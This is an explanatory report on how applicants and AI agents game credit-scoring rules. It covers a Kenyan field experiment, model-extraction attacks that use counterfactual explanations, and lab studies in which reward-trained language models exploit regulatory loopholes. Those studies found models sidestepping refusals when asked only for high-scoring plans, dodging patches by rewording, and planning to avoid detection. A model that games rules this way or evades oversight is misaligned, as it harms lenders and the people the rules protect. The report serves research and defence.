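Since advice can't stop an agent from taking an easier route, the lender could stop rewarding that route. In the loan example, it could ignore unused credit and give two points for each €1,000 of debt paid off. Applicants would still pay off €1,000, and nobody would gain from a higher card limit, however easy an agent made it to get one.

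*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a score works best. Suppose a lender measures financial strength from 0 to 100. People at 60 or above always repay, people below 50 never do, and those in between repay only if they are careful, which the lender can't observe. The lender sets the cut-off at 60. If applicants are willing to improve by at least 10 points, everyone between 50 and 60 moves up to 60 and becomes a reliable borrower, so the lender makes no mistakes. If they are willing to improve by 30 points, people from 30 upwards do the same, and the lender still makes no mistakes. An agent that makes real improvement easier would therefore not harm the lender.

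If applicants will improve by only five points, the lender refuses some careful people who would have repaid. Unused credit could have helped to identify them. In simulations with one causal and one non-causal feature, Góis and colleagues found that the best score used both features when applicants could change little, and only the causal one when they could change a lot. If applicants changed more than the lender had expected, the score that used both features lost accuracy, while the purely causal one didn't. When hidden factors matter at every level of financial strength, a causal score always makes some errors, but its expected loss has a limit. There is no such limit for a score that uses non-causal features, because people can change those features until they mislead the lender completely.

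Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a lender that starts to account for gaming makes applicants worse off in the short term because fewer of them qualify. Applicants can still gain in the long term if a loan they can't repay would hurt them enough, for example because they would lose their home. A company that earns a fee for every approval its agent wins wouldn't share that long-term interest.

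The argument for causal scores also assumes that people can change the recorded value of a causal feature only by changing the feature itself. But the loan officer in 2009 lowered the customer's recorded liabilities by €13,000, though the customer had apparently not paid off any debt.

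## A field experiment in Kenya with disclosed decision rules

Most of the theoretical studies make assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their features. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They paid people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones and used the responses to train a decision rule that accounts for gaming. They compared it with a standard rule, both with and without telling people how the rules worked. The index EconPapers lists the article as published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026.

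They chose phones because many Kenyan lenders base small loans on phone data. By one 2018 estimate, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. People already game these scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, taken $30,000 in a day and vanished.

### The app and the weekly offers

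The 1,557 participants, all adults who owned smartphones, installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash instead, eventually up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) a week.

Each week the app offered participants a randomly assigned "challenge". In control weeks, people received a flat payment however they used their phones. Simple challenges paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call. Complex challenges, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The guess was a weighted sum of at most three behaviours, and payments rose steadily with that sum, with no cut-off.

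For the complex challenges, the researchers also randomised which rule set the payment and whether participants could see it. Everyone knew the target characteristic and the maximum reward, and participants with a disclosed rule also received the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders. One income rule paid 200 shillings, plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and minus another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening. The researchers had recorded each characteristic beforehand, so participants could not alter the recorded value, and any change in their behaviour in response to a rule was gaming.

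### What it costs to change a behaviour

Like Avasarala and colleagues, the researchers assume that costs rise with the square of the change. Moving a behaviour by *d* units from its natural level costs a person ½*cd*², so if a rule pays *β* per unit, the best response is

*d* = *β*/*c*

A person who makes two extra calls a week when paid 1 cent a call therefore has a *c* of 0.5. The researchers estimated *c* for 64 behaviours, including those in the table, by comparing weeks with simple challenges to control weeks. The table's last column gives the change the formula predicts.

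| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Weekly change at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The average length of a person's calls hardly responded to payment. Individual estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, for example, each extra cent brought 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. But there is strong evidence that people responded to the simple challenges overall (p < 0.001). Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

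### Training a rule that expects gaming

Standard training finds the weights that best predict a characteristic from people's natural behaviour. The manipulation-aware method chooses weights by the errors they would produce after people respond:

minimise E[ ( *y* − *α* − Σ *β*ₖ(*x*ₖ + *γβ*ₖ/*c*ₖ) )² ]

Here *y* is the payment the person should receive, *x*ₖ is the natural level of behaviour *k*, and *β*ₖ is the weight on that behaviour. The fixed amount *α* is the same for everyone, and *γ* is the person's gaming ability. If everyone had the same *γ*, a lower *α* would cancel the effect of gaming, so the harm comes from differences in *γ*.

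A made-up example with two features shows how this changes the weights. Suppose the right payment is $3 for each standard deviation of texting above the average, plus $2 for each standard deviation of calling, and the two behaviours are unrelated. Let *c* be 1 for texts and 10 for calls. Half of the participants ignore the rule and half respond fully.

Standard training gives texting a weight of 3 and calling a weight of 2. The people who respond add 3 steps of texting and 0.2 steps of calling, which raises their payments by 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.2 = $9.40. Paying everyone $4.70 less corrects the average, but the half who respond are still overpaid by $4.70, and the other half are underpaid by $4.70.

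Manipulation-aware training lowers the weights to about 1.4 for texts and 1.8 for calls, so texting now counts for less than calling even though it is still the better predictor. Gaming now adds only $2.28, which after the same kind of correction causes an error of $1.14 in either direction. The rule also makes new errors because it gives texting too little weight, but the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) still falls from $4.70 to about $2.

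The income rules in the experiment changed in a similar way. The standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The manipulation-aware rule added 0.54 cents for each call made and subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It did not include texts received, but subtracted a small amount for evening texts.

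Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a gatekeeper that retrains after each round of gaming, in a setting they chose to make gaming very harmful. When it retrained on only the latest data, it alternated between relying on the most easily gamed behaviour and largely ignoring it, and it still hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds. Retraining on all past data worked much better, with an average squared error of 7.2 against 6.9 for the manipulation-aware rule, but it took several rounds to reach that level.

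### Results with secret and disclosed rules

People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. Across all the complex challenges, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid more, compared with 75 per cent when the rule was disclosed. In the income challenge, people who knew the standard rule made about 14 more calls and sent 18 fewer texts a week than in control weeks, while people who had to guess made 5 fewer calls and sent 13 more texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant on its own.

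The main results compare what participants received with what they should have received. These are the typical errors across eight characteristics:

| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

With disclosure, the manipulation-aware rule's errors were 11 per cent smaller than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

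Disclosing the standard rule increased its errors by 23 per cent. Switching from a secret standard rule to a disclosed manipulation-aware one would increase a gatekeeper's errors by only 9.3 per cent, which Björkegren and colleagues treat as the loss of accuracy from transparency. Disclosing the manipulation-aware rule increased errors by 11 per cent compared with keeping it secret.

The model had predicted a cost of 9.8 per cent from the training data, so a gatekeeper might be able to estimate the cost before disclosing anything. But the model greatly overestimated the standard rule's error under disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. In the online appendix to the final article, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that the method works by avoiding rules prone to gaming, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

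One simulation supports this. Standard training on only the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change produced an income rule with a predicted error of $3.60 under disclosure, compared with $3.59 for the full method and $3.88 for standard training on all behaviours. Nearly all of the improvement for income therefore came from knowing which behaviours to avoid. For intelligence, neither method made much difference.

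The estimated cost of transparency is less certain than the advantage of the manipulation-aware rule. Some participants had already taken simple challenges that paid them to change the same behaviours, and this practice could have affected the results. When Björkegren and colleagues excluded them, the manipulation-aware rule's error under disclosure was still 12 per cent smaller than the standard rule's. But the cost of transparency disappeared, because the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed. The $5.12 estimate is imprecise (standard error $0.45), so the difference doesn't show that disclosure helps.

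The estimates also fell between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) put the cost at 23 per cent for the standard rule and about 8 per cent for the manipulation-aware one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) put it at 17 and 6 per cent.

### How far the results apply to lenders

The researchers assigned rules and disclosure at random, so the experiment is good evidence that ordinary people game a rule they can see, and that a gatekeeper can reduce the damage by preparing for it. It is much weaker evidence about how much disclosure would cost a lender.

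Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in income and intelligence to begin with, so those rules were only slightly better than paying everyone the same amount. A lender that can predict repayment well could lose more accuracy if applicants game its rules. The researchers also favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that these may be unusually sensitive to gaming.

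Participants saw only the whole formula or none of it. The CJEU requires companies to reveal less than the whole formula. Partial disclosure, such as a list of principal reasons or a single counterfactual, might lead to less gaming, or to more wrong guesses. Nobody was refused, so participants had no reason to appeal.

The stakes were also small. Payments under disclosed rules averaged about $3.50 to $4, close to the $4.80 of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time but far less than the €4,000 bank loan. In the simple challenges, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, so larger stakes would probably have led to more gaming.

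As of October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other work that had estimated such a rule, deployed it and evaluated it when people actually tried to game it.

### Measuring the costs again when applicants have agents

The participants had no AI agents, and the method assumed that the costs measured in the simple challenges would stay the same in the complex ones. Suppose that in the two-feature example an agent cuts *c* for texts from 1 to 0.1 for the half who respond. Under the weights of 1.4 and 1.8, they would add 14 steps of texting, and gaming would raise their payments by about $20 instead of $2.28. Retraining with the new cost would lower the weight on texts to about 0.35, but the typical error would be $2.80, only slightly less than the $3 from ignoring texts.

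If everyone had an equally good agent, the original weights of 3 and 2 would work again with a lower fixed amount, as long as no one's features reached their limits. In a simulation in the appendix, making gaming easier didn't reduce accuracy when everyone was equally good at it, though people still wasted effort. A lender would therefore have to measure how many applicants have agents and how much the agents differ, as well as how hard each change is on average.

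It could do this by repeating the simple challenges with people who use agents and people who don't. The appendix describes how a lender whose files already contain gamed behaviour can vary its existing rule at random and estimate natural behaviour and costs together, but the results depend more heavily on the model being right. The appendix also adapts the method to applicants whom the lender sees only once. When the researchers mimicked this by using one paid week per participant, the cost estimates, averaged over many random samples, were close to the original ones. A real lender would have only one sample, and varying a loan rule at random would mean treating identical applicants differently.

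The model would also have to change. It gives each person a single gaming ability that applies to every behaviour, but an agent might make texting trivial without helping to persuade other people to call. The lender would need to estimate separately how hard each behaviour is to change for applicants with agents. The model also assumes that each additional text is harder to send than the last. That is reasonable for a person, but software can send the thousandth text as easily as the first, so an agent might send enough texts to earn the maximum payment.

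A survey would be quicker than another experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The answers distinguished poorly between behaviours. For seven behaviours used in the rules, they implied values of *c* between 3.8 and 5.9, while the measured values ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. Even so, in simulations with disclosed rules, training on the survey's values gave about four-fifths of the improvement for income that training on the measured values did, but no improvement for intelligence. A lender could survey people who build agents to learn which features have become easy to change, then run experiments on those features first.

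If an agent had pooled many participants' phone records and payments, its clients could have responded to the secret rules much as if the researchers had disclosed them. The measured loss of accuracy from disclosing the rules would then shrink, but only because the secret rules would make more mistakes.

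## Attack experiments that reconstruct models from explanations

An agent can work out a secret rule from fewer refusals if each one comes with a precise explanation. Researchers study how many it needs through *model extraction*, which means building a working copy of a model from its answers and explanations. They train a model, query it as an outsider would, and train a copy on the replies. They then measure the copy's *agreement* with the original, which is the share of new people about whom the two make the same decision.

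### Why a counterfactual reveals more than a refusal

A lender's *decision boundary* separates the profiles it approves from those it refuses. A refusal shows only which side of the boundary a profile is on. A counterfactual explanation gives a second profile, just across the boundary from the refused one.

Suppose a lender considers only monthly income and liabilities, and €100 more income makes up for €2,000 more in liabilities. On a chart of the two, the boundary between approval and refusal is a straight line. The lender refuses someone with an income of €1,900 and liabilities of €23,000, and explains that an income of €2,650 would have been enough. It refuses a second person with the same income but liabilities of €13,000, and says that €2,150 would have been enough. These two points determine the whole line. An agent can now calculate that the first person would also qualify with the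 same income and liabilities of €8,000, an option the lender never mentioned.

One counterfactual can be enough if the lender chooses it by shortest straight-line distance on the chart. If €100 of income or €1,000 of liabilities counts as one step, the closest passing profile to the first person's has an income of €2,500 and liabilities of €20,000. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so this counterfactual reveals the line's slope as well as a point on it.

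*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for models that add up weighted features, including logistic regression, a common method of credit scoring. One exact counterfactual reveals the whole rule if the distance is smooth, like the straight-line distance above. For other distances, such as the sum of the separate changes, the attacker needs at most one more counterfactual than there are features, so at most 21 for a lender that uses 20 features.

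*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) proves that when the boundary is a smooth curve, the path to the closest counterfactual still meets it at a right angle. Each counterfactual gives the boundary's direction at only one point, so the agent needs more of them to trace the curve.

### The first copies

The first study to copy models this way was *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* by Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020). They trained neural networks to predict whether Americans in census data earned over $50,000, whether offenders in Florida would reoffend, and whether credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. The copier sent in profiles of people from the same population and received a decision and a counterfactual for each. The last column of the table gives the agreement copiers achieved from decisions alone, usually with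 many more queries.

| Data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 89% | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 87–89% | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Card default | 97% | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The copier gained a significant advantage from knowing what real people's data look like, but not from knowing the original network's design. With random made-up profiles, copies matched the original's decisions on the census data only 84 to 86 per cent of the time after 1,000 queries. Copies improved when the service returned several counterfactuals per query, but honest applicants would also like several to choose from.

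Copies made this way tend to place the boundary midway between the refused profile and the counterfactual, but the real boundary is right next to the counterfactual. In the example, a copy might approve the first person at an income of about €2,300, although the lender requires €2,650.

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, corrected this by also asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which lies just back on the refused side. They proved that one such pair is enough to copy a linear model exactly. They tested the method on two artificial datasets, two consumer-credit datasets and one of Boston house prices. It produced better copies than the 2020 method with few queries, but the gap narrowed as queries increased. The method's weakness is that lenders rarely tell approved applicants how they could have been refused.

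Dissanayake and Dutta needed counterfactuals only for refused profiles. They trained the copy to treat each counterfactual as a point near the boundary. With 400 queries, their copies agreed with the originals in 94 to 99 per cent of test cases across four datasets, compared with 89 to 92 per cent for the 2020 method. They also compared six ways of generating counterfactuals, using home-equity credit data. After 200 queries, agreement was 95 or 96 per cent for five of them, including one that changes only features people can alter. It was 82 per cent for the sixth, which uses a neural network to generate realistic profiles.

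### Results since 2025

More recent attacks have copied some non-linear models exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) reconstructs decision trees, which sort people with a series of questions such as whether liabilities exceed €10,000. The attack submits a profile with values in the middle of the possible range. If the closest counterfactual differs only in having liabilities of €10,000, the attack has found one of the tree's thresholds. It splits the range at that threshold and repeats the process in each part until that part contains no counterfactual. The method also works on random forests, which combine many trees, and it needed far fewer queries than the previous exact attack on single trees.

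The explanation service has to find the closest counterfactual within any range the attacker names. Magara, Zhang and colleagues note in *CUTPURSE* (2026) that deployed services rarely do this. They tested two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, which score how much each feature contributed to a decision and so give explanations more like an American refusal notice. Across six datasets, using these scores to choose which features to vary in the next query worked no better on average than choosing features at random.

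LIME also reports a range of values for each factor, such as liabilities between €10,000 and €20,000. Using the ends of these ranges raised agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by up to 41 points on a dataset about crops. By default, LIME calculates the ranges from the data behind the explanations rather than from the model's rule, so attackers with similar data could calculate them about as well themselves. An attack that did this without requesting explanations averaged 80 per cent agreement, compared with 76 per cent for an earlier attack that relied on LIME.

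This suggests that a list of principal reasons does little to help an attacker copy a model. But the attackers also received the probability of each outcome with every reply, which a refusal notice doesn't normally include, so a list might help more when the attacker otherwise learns only a yes or no. None of the six datasets concerned lending.

It is often unclear how much of an attack's success is due to the explanations. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that many also changed something else, such as the search method. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe.

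### Searching a copy offline

With a copy of the lender's model, an agent can test thousands of versions of a client's profile without contacting the lender. It can discard the ones the client can't achieve or fake, and submit the easiest of the rest. The lender then receives a single application, which passes. Repeated attempts were the best clue to manipulation at the European bank, and an offline search would not produce any.

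A copy's average agreement with the original probably overstates how useful it is for designing applications. A search for the easiest profile that passes ends at the copy's boundary, where the copy and the original are most likely to disagree. If the copy puts the limit on liabilities for the first person at €9,000 instead of €8,000, a client who pays down to exactly €9,000 will be refused. A cautious agent might aim for €7,000, and the client would then get the loan but repay €1,000 more than necessary. The extraction studies measured agreement, so they don't show how often an application designed on a copy would succeed.

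Honest applicants could also use a copy of the lender's model. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could check their chances before applying, since each credit-card application can lower their credit score. But the copy predicts only the lender's decision, so it helps a client who hides €15,000 of debt as much as one who pays it off.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. The calculation that finds one is nearly the same as the usual search for a counterfactual, which looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Approval is correct if the change makes a loan applicant creditworthy, but if it only makes the applicant look creditworthy, much as cough drops hid hospital visitors' Covid symptoms, the changed profile is an adversarial example.

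Many counterfactual methods start from the applicant's profile and move towards approval in small steps, so a different starting point can lead to a different answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models to exploit this. In one example, changing a male loan applicant's age by half a year led the search to a much easier route to approval. In tests on loan and crime data, small changes like this made recourse up to 20 times easier for a chosen group, while an auditor who ran the usual search would see equal treatment.

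The researchers were worried about dishonest lenders and designed these models to be unstable, so ordinary models may be less sensitive. Still, an agent with a copy of a model could start the search from many points and might find an easier change than the one in the refusal notice.

### What explanations reveal about other people

Explanations can reveal whose records a lender used to train its model. Models often fit those records more closely than others, so the distance from a person's profile to the counterfactual can hint at whether the lender used their record. This could show that the person had borrowed from the lender. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attack on home-equity data identified 5 per cent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. On several other combinations of data and method, the attack did little better than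 guessing.

Some systems use a real customer's record as the counterfactual, which shows one person's finances to another. Otto and colleagues cite research on replacing such records with anonymised ones, though this makes the explanations somewhat worse.

The files of a company that runs agents would also be sensitive. In another study from the review, attackers who obtained a person's SHAP scores could estimate the private data behind them, in tests that included services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attack can work even if the person's record was never in the training data, so protecting that data doesn't prevent it.

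### Defences and their cost to honest applicants

Aïvodji and colleagues needed only 100 queries to reach at least 87 per cent agreement with the original model, so a *query limit* would have to be well below 100. A lender could easily allow each person only two or three applications a year. This would stop one person from copying a complex model, but not a company with 400 clients who each apply once. Oksuz and colleagues list only partial evidence that query limits work and give no figure for the burden on applicants. The limits would mainly burden people who need several attempts to correct mistakes.

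Magara and colleagues tested coarser reasons by withholding the ranges that LIME reports. For one crop model, agreement between the original and an existing attack's copy fell from 80 to 40 per cent, but an attack that calculated its own ranges reached 92 per cent. They didn't measure how much less useful the explanations became. Withholding the ranges would deprive honest applicants without an agent of helpful information that a capable attacker could calculate.

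*Noise* has had mixed results. In one study in the review, distorting the explanations of image classifiers changed the accuracy of copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, combining noise with other alterations reduced leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3 per cent on average. That study also used images, so the 3.3 per cent doesn't show whether a borrower could still follow the advice.

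A lender that adds noise to the limits in its notices, but still promises approval to applicants who meet them, can never state a limit looser than the true one. Suppose it subtracts a random amount between zero and €2,000 from the true limit on liabilities. Applicants would then pay off €1,000 more than necessary on average. An agent that had collected many notices and knew how the noise worked could average it out and closely estimate the true limit, so honest applicants would pay off extra debt without the noise stopping agents that pool notices.

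*Differential privacy* adds controlled randomness to a calculation so that the result barely depends on any one person's record. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024) describes building it into the system that generates counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues report that this reduced agreement towards the level that copiers reach without counterfactuals, while the explanations kept some of their value. The review doesn't quantify the loss.

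A lender can also train its decision model with differential privacy. This limits what the model and its explanations reveal about training records, but an attacker can still copy the model. Oksuz and colleagues add that differential privacy may move the decision boundary and make recourse harder to act on.

*Detection of probing* looks for queries that don't resemble those of ordinary customers. It may catch an attacker who invents strange profiles to search for the decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues expect it to fail against their own attack, which uses few queries, chooses them all in advance and can spread them over several accounts. If a company's clients submit genuine applications, there may be nothing unusual to detect. These studies don't report a false alarm rate, but an honest person who retries several times could easily look like an attacker.

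### How the tests differ from a real refusal

The tests allow hundreds of free queries and usually return exact counterfactuals immediately. A real applicant gets a few general reasons or, under European law, perhaps a counterfactual some weeks later. The attackers in the tests also know the value of every feature, whereas a lender may use an outside credit score or records that the applicant hasn't seen. A lender can also change its model while an agent is still collecting replies.

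An agent with real clients has the advantage of not having to invent realistic profiles, because its clients come from the population that applies for loans.

In Europe, the closest case to the tests would be a company whose several hundred clients all applied to one lender under the same model and obtained a counterfactual whenever the lender refused them. The results of Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that the company could build a close copy of the model from 400 such decisions if it knew all the features. In the United States, the company would have to rely mainly on the decisions themselves and would probably need many more clients.

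A lender could make its model much easier to copy by offering an online tool that shows how any change to an application would affect the decision. One agent could then gather in an afternoon the information it would otherwise need hundreds of clients to collect. If the tool allowed only small changes to a verified customer's own profile, it would still be useful to that customer in many ways, but a company with many customers' logins could still combine the answers.

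## Laboratory experiments on what AI agents do with rules and refusals

An agent with a good copy of a lender's model can find applications that would pass. Its developer's training and the client's request then influence whether it suggests paying off a debt, moving the debt to a relative or lying about it. Researchers have tested both influences, though mostly in simulations and with models that are now a year or more old.

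### The advice of ordinary language models

In the mildest case, an applicant asks a chatbot what to do. Xie and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, all OpenAI models, how much effort each applicant should put into each feature, weighing that effort against the reward. The models couldn't see the decision rule, but their answers were compared with the theoretical best response, which makes full use of it.

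Effort on causal features counted as improvement, and effort on non-causal features counted as gaming. In the loan setting, the same effort moved the non-causal features two to four times as far as the causal ones. The table shows the average effort per feature, with a minus sign where applicants lowered the feature.

| Loan feature | Causal? | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
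| Debt ratio | Yes | −0.03 | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.50 |
| Monthly income | Yes | −0.26 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Use of revolving credit | No | −0.42 | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.55 |
| Open credit lines | No | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Real-estate loans | No | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 advises owing less, earning more and using less of one's credit, which is roughly what a debt counsellor would say. The best response is mainly to take out more real-estate loans and to earn a little less, because the lender's rule rewards both. Going by these averages, about 58 per cent of the effort in GPT-5's advice goes into causal features, compared with 18 per cent in the best response.

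The sensible advice hardly helped anyone get a loan. It raised the average score by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.095 for the best response. In the other four settings, every model achieved more than half of the best response's gain, and GPT-5 sometimes exceeded the full gain. So knowing the rule mattered far more for loans than elsewhere, probably because nobody would guess that this lender favored real-estate loans. A refusal notice that mentioned them would reveal this preference to an agent. But the simulation had no refusals or explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a notice would close.

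Xie and colleagues also measured, in two versions, whether applicants became more deserving. The first version treated the lender's own rule as the truth. In that version, the best response improved loan applicants by only 0.001, so its higher scores were almost pure gaming, and GPT-5's advice made applicants very slightly worse. The second version used a more complex model as the truth, and GPT-5's clients improved by 0.092, nearly all of which the lender's rule missed. Both versions rely on fitted models, not on borrowers who followed the advice, so it is hard to say which is closer to reality.

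The causal label also needs careful interpretation. In the public assistance setting, income counts as causal because it helps determine who qualifies. All three models therefore advised people to earn less, and the simulation counted this as an improvement, though a benefits agency would be unlikely to.

The models could only divide effort among the listed features, so they could not propose a false statement or a feature the researchers hadn't thought of. The newest model, GPT-5, is from August 2025.

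### Training a model by reward

A company that runs agents could go further and reward its model in training for whatever got clients approved. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this kind of training in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, such as those on airline tickets, credit cards and drug patents, and removed the amendments that regulators, courts or companies later made to close loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 put the same loopholes in invented worlds.

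The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the text of the rules, its role and the outcomes that earn or lose points. A traveller, for instance, gets a point for every dollar saved on a ticket and 50 for arriving. The possible actions and their effects stayed hidden. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model wrote a group of plans in plain language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from the hidden list, worked out the consequences under fixed rules and calculated the score.
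3. Training made the plans with above-average rewards more likely.
4. Every successful exploit produced a *patch*, a new rule forbidding it, which the model saw in the next round.

The reward for a valid plan was

*R* = *η* + *q*

where *η* is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't, and *q* is the plan's rank within its group, from 0 to 1. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. The best plan in a group could therefore earn 2 if it set a record and 1.5 otherwise. Nothing in the instructions told the model to look for loopholes.

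In the systems based on real regulations, the AI's plans still exploited the gaps addressed by 61.25 per cent of the historical fixes, and 90.85 per cent of the plans matched a known fix. Gemini did the matching, and its results agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 test pairs.

One airline plan matched nine of the ten fixes. It recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. It advised taking only carry-on luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the final destination. It also advised against linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking, because linking one would make the pattern easier for the airline to detect. As with the borrower who clears a credit card with a relative's money, nobody has to state anything false, yet the rule fails to achieve its purpose. SocioHack is therefore good evidence for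 the third link in the chain, a change that leaves the target as it was. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because the airline that might notice was also simulated.

These loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have remembered some instead of discovering them. The planted loopholes reduce this problem, and the advantage of training mostly disappeared on them. The table gives the percentage of fixes each method found with the same number of plans.

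| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reward | 61 | 52 | 52 |
| Sampling all plans in one pass | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Prompting with the growing list of patches | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and varies instructions | 53 | 52 | 59 |

An untrained model that wrote many plans did better in the invented worlds than a trained one. But training on the real regulations carried over to new rules. The best version of a model trained only on those regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in each of the other two sets than a model trained on that set. A company might therefore be able to train an agent on one group of lenders and use it on others.

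Many of the plans might fail in practice. An AI judge rated the feasibility of the trained model's plans from 1 to 4, and the averages were 2.8 for the real regulations, 2.2 for the planted loopholes and 1.9 for the invented worlds.

### Refusals, self-criticism and penalties as safeguards

The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for weaknesses in the rules, but almost never when they asked for plans that would score well, even though those plans exploited the same weaknesses. An applicant has no reason to ask for a loophole when they can just ask the agent to get them approved, so a developer that relies on its model to reject harmful-sounding requests would miss most of this behaviour.

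When asked to check its own work, the model flagged 37 per cent of the loopholes it had found through training. It was most reliable when the plan mentioned something plainly illegal or unethical. It tended to miss loopholes that depended on vague procedures or on how several institutions interact. Moving a debt to a relative for a few days is probably closer to the kind it tended to miss.

The researchers also multiplied the point penalties for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. In the social-media system, the penalty for a suspended account was normally 100 points and rose to 2,000 at the highest setting. With heavier penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many. A penalty did limit gaming in the earlier loan example, but that lender caught one gamer in five. A plan that follows the letter of the rules may seldom trigger a penalty, in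 which case raising the penalty won't deter much. Lenders would do better to improve detection before they raise penalties.

Changes to the training process did no better. In three high-stakes systems, the strongest change, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced the share of fixes found from 70 to 57 per cent. Patches didn't end the problem either. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five systems, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout, although scores usually peaked early. It found 32 in the credit-card system. Later plans there often kept the same trick and adopted the wording of the patch, because many patches had banned a visible result and left the mechanism intact. A lender would make the same mistake if it responded to applicants clearing their credit cards by requiring a zero balance on the day of application. A rule based on the average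 balance over six months would be harder to satisfy with a short loan from a relative.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a small open model from 2025. Four other open models found 46 to 52 per cent of the historical fixes after the same training. None of the tests used the leading commercial models or agents that can operate websites. Because the trained models wrote plans and never filed anything, Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of damage.

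### Whether a stated reason helps an agent try again

An ordinary client's agent reads a refusal and tries again, without being retrained each time. The closest method in SocioHack prompted the model with the growing list of patches. The model was the same as in the training runs and saw its patches accumulate in the same way, but it never learned from the scores. With real regulations, this method found 43 per cent of the fixes, compared with 54 per cent for the method that wrote all its plans in one pass and got no feedback.

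The evidence that feedback is useless or harmful to an agent without retraining is thin. With the planted loopholes, the order reversed, at 46 to 44 per cent. Liu and colleagues say the result is weak because a model whose weights don't change stays close to what it would have written anyway. A patch also removes an option that worked, whereas a counterfactual explanation in a refusal notice adds one, so SocioHack is better evidence of how an agent copes with new rules than of whether reasons help it reapply.

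Some experiments with AI agents' own tools are closer to testing a refusal. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), three models chose edits to a system from a catalogue over many rounds. About 30 per cent of the time, they proposed edits that the system already contained or had rejected. Adding one sentence that identified those edits as already included or rejected reduced this to 9 per cent, while listing the same edits without that sentence made little difference. A clearly stated rejection, even without reasons, therefore saves an agent from wasting attempts. This would spare a lender some repeat attempts, but it would also make manipulation harder to spot if the lender detects it by counting attempts.

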